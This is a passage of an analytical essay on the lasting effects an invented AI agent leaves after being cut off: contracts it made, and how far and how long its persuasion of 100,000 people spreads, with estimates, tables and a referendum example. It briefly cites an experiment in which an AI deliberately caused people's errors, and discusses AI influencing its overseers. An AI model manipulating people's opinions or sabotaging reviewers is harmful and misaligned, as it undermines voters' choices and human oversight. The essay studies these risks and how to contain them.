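A spending limit works best if it is built into the agent's access to money as well as its instructions. A private instruction to spend no more than $5,000 reduces the agent's actual authority, but a supplier who doesn't know about it may still rely on apparent authority. The operator can tell suppliers about the limit, or give the agent a payment account that rejects larger amounts. A limit on total outstanding orders is just as useful. If the invented agent could have no more than ten undelivered orders at once, cancelling them would cost $10,000 instead of $30,000 at the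 same resale price.

Every offer the agent sends should have an expiry date, so that a supplier can't accept it weeks after the cut-off. Contracts can also set a fixed cancellation fee. At $250 per order, cancelling all 30 outstanding orders would cost $7,500, which is $22,500 less than without the clause. Suppliers may charge more for this flexibility. If they added $100 to each of the 40 orders, or $4,000 in total, the clause would be worth buying when the chance of such a cut-off was above about 18% ($4,000 divided by $22,500).

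Businesses can also settle harder questions by contract, such as whose action an automated message is and when either side may cancel an obvious error. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for automated contracts at the European Law Institute, titled *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The institute has not yet approved these terms, but in 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts.

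The operator also needs a register of commitments that doesn't depend on the agent. Each entry should record the other party, the promise, the amount, the deadline, the cancellation terms and the messages that led to the commitment. The register should include unanswered offers and assurances that fall short of a contract. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent disputes about whether a contract was formed are really about who acted and with what authority. Without these records, an operator may be unable to show that an order exceeded the agent's limits, or even that the agent placed it.

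Finally, the operator should notify everyone in the register on the day of the cut-off, and publish a notice for people who aren't in it. The notice should give the time the agent's authority ended, withdraw any open offers and name a person to contact. Anyone who receives it can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority. A separate notice cancelling a particular order can also limit damages, because the other party then has to stop adding to its losses.

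In 1924, Rockingham County in North Carolina told the Luten Bridge Company to stop building a bridge that the county no longer wanted. The company, which had spent about $1,900 by then, finished the bridge anyway and sued for about $18,300. In 1929, a federal appeals court held that the company could recover its lost profit and what it had spent before the notice, but nothing for the work it did afterwards.

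## How large the legacy could be

Cancelling the invented agent's outstanding orders would cost its operator about $30,000. The effect of its 100,000 persuasive conversations is harder to add up, because opinions fade and spread and nobody keeps a record of them. A rough estimate is that the change in opinion remaining after about ten months would equal 1,900 people moving from complete disagreement with the agent to complete agreement. The real figure would probably be lower. But even a small or fading effect can matter a great deal if people make a lasting decision before it disappears.

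### An estimate for 100,000 conversations

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

remaining effect = people reached × effect at first × retention × 1 / (1 − R)

The last factor adds the people whom persuaded people go on to persuade. With R at 0, it equals 1 and drops out.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found an average shift of 12.9 points right after a conversation and 1.9 points after a median of ten months. Across 100,000 people, a 12.9-point average adds up to the equivalent of 12,900 people each moving from 0 to 100. After ten months, the remaining shift is equivalent to 1,900 people moving that far, with a range of 400 to 3,300 based on the confidence interval.

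A full shift is a unit of distance, so 1,900 full shifts doesn't mean 1,900 converts.

The calculation assumes that every conversation is with a different person, that the invented agent is as persuasive as the AI models in the experiments, and that its listeners resemble the participants. The last assumption is the main reason to treat 1,900 as an upper estimate. The participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, they typically talked for 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. The elite debaters had also picked the policy issues because they expected to argue them well.

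Outside a paid survey, most people don't reply. In the 2026 American midterm campaign, one firm sent more than 3 million AI-written texts and got just over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). At that rate, the invented agent would have to text about 8.6 million people to hold its 100,000 conversations. Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. The transcripts suggested these recruits were less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than the survey participants.

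Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey experiment's effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Of the 1,900 full shifts, 14% is about 270. But the question was about YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, and someone who chooses to talk with an agent for 15 minutes is probably paying more attention than someone watching one of those advertisements.

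### How far the effect spreads

Marketing research offers the best measurements of R, although it mostly records whether people pass a message on, which is easier than changing someone's mind. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts, Peretti and Frumin, 2016) reports on campaigns that used software to track who recruited whom. A detergent campaign had an R of 0.041, so its 960,954 initial participants brought in about 41,000 more. A gun-control petition had an R of 0.583 and grew from 22,582 people to 54,172. No campaign that used the software reached an R of 1. The highest, at 0.769, was a hurricane appeal in which a television channel promised a dollar for each participant.

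Watts and his co-authors argued that a company with a large audience doesn't need an R of 1. An agent that can hold 100,000 conversations is in the same position. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Harvard Business Review, 2007), a shorter version of their argument, uses the same formula for the total reached as the one used here.

Other data point to a lower R. Messy Matters' *This Post Won't Go Viral* describes research on how things spread in six online settings. Only 1% to 6% of adoptions happened more than one step away from someone who had adopted independently. If R is the same at every step, that share equals R², which puts R between about 0.1 and 0.25. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan Management Review in *The Myth About Viral Marketing* that most content dies out within one generation.

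The persuasion experiments provide another check. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, ordinary crowd workers paid to persuade moved their partners by 4.7 points, just over a third of the AI's 12.9. Someone persuaded by an AI would therefore need almost three such conversations to shift others by as much, in total, as the AI had shifted them. Few people have that many about a tax policy. An R of about 0.1 is a reasonable guess for ordinary political opinions, and 0.5 is generous.

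| R | Multiplier | Full shifts after ten months, 100,000 conversations | Range from the confidence interval | Same formula, 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,900 | 400 to 3,300 | 1.9 million |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2,100 | 440 to 3,700 | 2.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3,800 | 800 to 6,600 | 3.8 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19,000 | 4,000 to 33,000 | 19 million |

These figures are based on the assumption that people persuaded at second or third hand keep the same share of the effect as those who talked with the agent. The multiplier becomes very sensitive to changes in R as R approaches 1. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.15 adds about 6% to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

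At R = 1, the formula divides by zero, and at R = 1.2 it gives a multiplier of −5, because the sum behind it only settles on a total if each step is smaller than the one before. At 1 or above, the result depends on the size of the population. In the simplest epidemic model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share z that the idea eventually reaches satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

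For R = 1.1, z is about 18%, and for R = 1.5 it is about 58%. In a country of 50 million people, an idea with an R of 1.1 would reach nearly 9 million. That total would be almost the same whether the agent had started with 1,000 people or 10,000, and whether or not it was cut off after the idea had taken hold.

### A thousand times as many conversations

A large company's chatbot could hold 100 million conversations. If each were with a different American adult, it would reach nearly two-fifths of them, since Chen and colleagues describe 130 million people as roughly half of American adults. If the effect spread to no one else, the 1.9 million full shifts left after ten months would average 0.7 points per American adult.

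If those points turned directly into votes, with 0.7% of voters switching from one candidate to the other, the lead would change by about 1.5 percentage points, which was about Donald Trump's national lead over Kamala Harris in 2024. But to have that effect, the same chatbot would have to argue for one side in every conversation, nearly a year before the vote, without provoking a response from the other side.

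The last entry in the table is impossible within one country. With R at 0.9, 100 million conversations would affect a billion people, almost four times the number of American adults. People the chatbot has persuaded will mostly know others who have already talked with it, so R has to fall as conversations increase. The formula therefore works best when an agent reaches a small part of the population.

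### When a fading effect decides something permanent

A temporary change of opinion can have long-term effects if it lasts until the day of a decision. A law passed in that time stays in force until someone repeals it, even if opinion returns to where it began. After two companies merge, they combine their staff and close offices, so shareholders who regret their vote can't easily separate them again. Deaths in a war can't be undone if the people who supported it later change their minds.

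On 18 September 1997, Wales voted on whether to have its own assembly. The proposal passed by 6,721 votes, with 559,419 in favour and 552,698 against. If 3,361 people had switched from yes to no, it would have failed. The assembly opened in 1999, gained more powers and is now the Welsh parliament.

Suppose the invented agent had argued against the assembly with 100,000 Welsh adults, about one in 22 eligible voters. Turnout was about half, so about 50,000 of them would have voted. If we count each point on the agreement scale as one vote per hundred people, the result depends on when the conversations took place.

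| Time of the conversations | Effect on polling day | Votes switched | Enough to change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 12.9 points | 6,450 | Yes |
| A month before | about 5.2 points | 2,600 | No |
| Ten months before | 1.9 points | 950 | No |

If the agent had spread its conversations evenly over the 60 days before the vote, about half the effect, or roughly 3,300 votes, would have remained on polling day. That is almost exactly the number needed. An operator who cut the agent off that evening would have been one day too late, even though most of the effect would soon have faded.

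These are laboratory effects. With the experts' median discount of 14%, even conversations on the day before would have switched only about 900 votes.

Close votes are also rare. Switching 6,450 of 1.1 million votes changes a side's lead by about 1.2 points. If that lead is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 points ahead and 20 points behind, the switch would reverse about 3% of such referendums. A short-lived effect of this size would therefore usually not change the result.

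When it does decide something, the decision tends to last. Among more than 800 state policies that Americans decided in close referendums after 1900, those that passed were over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later than those that failed. Rejections can be less final, because supporters may try again. American towns that narrowly reject a land-conservation measure often hold another vote and pass one later. Wales rejected an assembly by about four to one in 1979. If the 1997 vote had also failed, the Welsh might still have got an assembly by now.

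### Why the effect may stay small

Chen and colleagues make the most careful case that AI persuasion is a modest threat. They separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that most research has tested only the second. They estimated that showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific, the survey platform, had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

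They calculate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. But they assumed that a video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life and that a chatbot keeps all of it, which favours the chatbot. If the video kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, a vote would cost about $7, much less than with a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le found in 2026 that newer models persuade better than advertisements, but better arguments don't make people more likely to start a conversation with a chatbot.

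The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is currently widespread in the real world, or more effective there than human-written content. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or moderators have flagged as misleading is labelled as AI-generated, though this share leaves out AI-generated content that nobody recognised as such. The report also points out that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a survey. A person who gives a researcher a new opinion on pensions loses nothing if that opinion is wrong.

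Rival messages reduce the effect further. If an equally persuasive agent argues the opposite case with 80,000 similar people, the invented agent's net effect after ten months falls from 1,900 full shifts to 380. The rival can keep talking after the cut-off and soon cancel what remains of the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who consider AI persuasion a serious concern, say that limited attention, existing opinions and platforms' identity checks could also limit it.

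Most people aren't asking chatbots to change their minds, either. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that most political questions to chatbots were factual, such as when the election would take place. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), 160 ChatGPT users put the same questions to their own accounts just before the vote. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could draw on its memory of the user, its answers leaned very slightly towards the user's party, which would tend to reinforce opinions instead of changing them.

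Chatbots recommend candidates more often in longer conversations. Yale researchers had about 2,500 regular chatbot users look into their state's Senate race, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) reports that 36% of them asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the recommendations were accurate or biased. A chatbot that matches people to candidates by their stated views may affect many votes without changing anyone's views.

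Opinions are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), that conversations with an AI can get people to sign petitions and give money. But the conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably produce the most action, and conversations packed with information, which work well on opinions, had less effect on behaviour. The 1,900 full shifts could therefore mean many extra votes or almost none.

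### What could make it large

Burtell and Woodside raised the opposite worry in *Artificial Influence* (2023), before most of these experiments were run. They expected AI systems to build long relationships with users and to tailor each argument to one person. Human movements grow slowly because they spread from person to person. An AI, they argued, could talk with millions of people at once and change mass opinion before political institutions had time to adjust. In the formula, the number of people reached could be so large that R wouldn't matter.

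The audience they imagined now exists. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, and 12% do so several times a day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If that quarter is about 65 million adults, they could hold 100 million conversations in less than two days. They open the chatbot themselves, so a company that wanted to persuade its own users would not have to pay for advertisements or wait for replies to texts. Chen and colleagues' main objection applies to outsiders trying to start a conversation, and much less to whoever controls a chatbot that people already use.

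Money is also a weaker barrier. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation. At that rate, 100 million conversations would cost $239 million to $368 million, less than 3% of the $14 billion that Burtell and Woodside give for American political advertising before the 2020 election. Willing listeners are scarcer than money, because no outsider could find that many at those prices.

Repeated conversations could enlarge the lasting effect as well as the immediate one. Under the decay model in which an effect loses 60% in the first month and 11% a month after that, a year of monthly conversations would leave almost seven times as much effect as a single conversation, measured ten months after the last one. This assumes each conversation adds as much as the first, which can't be right, because twelve shifts of 12.9 points would exceed the whole scale. But even a third of that gain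 would more than double the estimate.

If a movement had an R of 1 or more, meaning each member recruited at least one other person on average, the agent's own reach would hardly matter. No evidence so far shows that the GPT-4o campaign or the spiral personas have reached that rate.

The formula also misses influence on a few powerful people, because it gives a head of government and a student equal weight. One changed mind can reverse a committee's five-to-four decision, and an agent that drafts briefings for a committee member may talk with that person every day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment in which 108 people did half-hour tasks involving 40,000-word documents with an AI that was trying to cause mistakes. The AI raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The participants weren't officials, but officials also rely on summaries of documents they have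 no time to read.

People who check AI systems are especially important because their judgement affects whether a cut-off happens. In 2022, Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to examine whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Over many conversations, he came to believe that the model was sentient. Burtell and Woodside use the case to show that a system can persuade someone even if nobody designed it to. But one persuaded person may not be enough. Lemoine's supervisor dismissed his claim, and Google put Lemoine on leave. Senior people also have colleagues, rivals and staff who can object, but a leader who can act alone may not have to listen to them.

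The evidence suggests that a single agent that talks once with each person has a small effect on opinion. The argument for large effects is strongest for systems that people already consult every day, but experiments provide little evidence either way about those. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risk could rise sharply as developers train models on what persuades people and users come to depend on them, or it could level off because of real-world obstacles.

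### The different effects side by side

Opinions are only part of what the invented agent leaves behind. The table sets them beside the other effects.

| What remains | Typical duration | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | What would make it self-sustaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted opinions | More than half gone in a month, about 14% left after ten | Anyone who can reach the same people | Another conversation with each person | Each persuaded person persuading at least one more |
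| Followers | Months to decades | The followers themselves, or the operator by restoring the system | Winning back their trust, or running the system again | Recruits replacing those who leave, with a successor or a doctrine to copy |
| Published text | Most readers gone within days, half the pages after about 15 years | Each host, for its own copy | Little for the original page, more with every copy | People quoting and copying it faster than copies disappear |
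| Text in a model's training data | Until the developer retires the model | The developer, unless the weights are public | Retraining, which is rarely practical | Later models learning from earlier ones' output |
| Trusted roles and access | Until someone withdraws them | The project or company that gave them | Minutes to remove access, about 300 hours to review 600 changes | A successor using the name, or allies with roles of their own |
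| Contracts | Until both sides perform, settle or run out of time to sue | The operator and the other party | About $30,000 for the 30 cancelled orders | Automatic renewal, or powers the operator can't revoke |
| Decisions made while the effect lasted | Often decades | The voters, legislature or board that decided | A new campaign and vote, and sometimes no remedy at all | Organisations and interests that come to depend on the decision |

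For the invented agent, the opinions would cost the most to reverse. A corrective conversation with all 100,000 people would cost between $239,000 and $368,000 at Chen and colleagues' recruitment prices, several times the damages on the orders. After ten months, the operator would still have to pay the same amount to reach all 100,000 people, although only about a seventh of the original shift would be left to correct. A correction is therefore worth most in the first days after a cut-off, or before a vote or another decision that can't easily be reversed.
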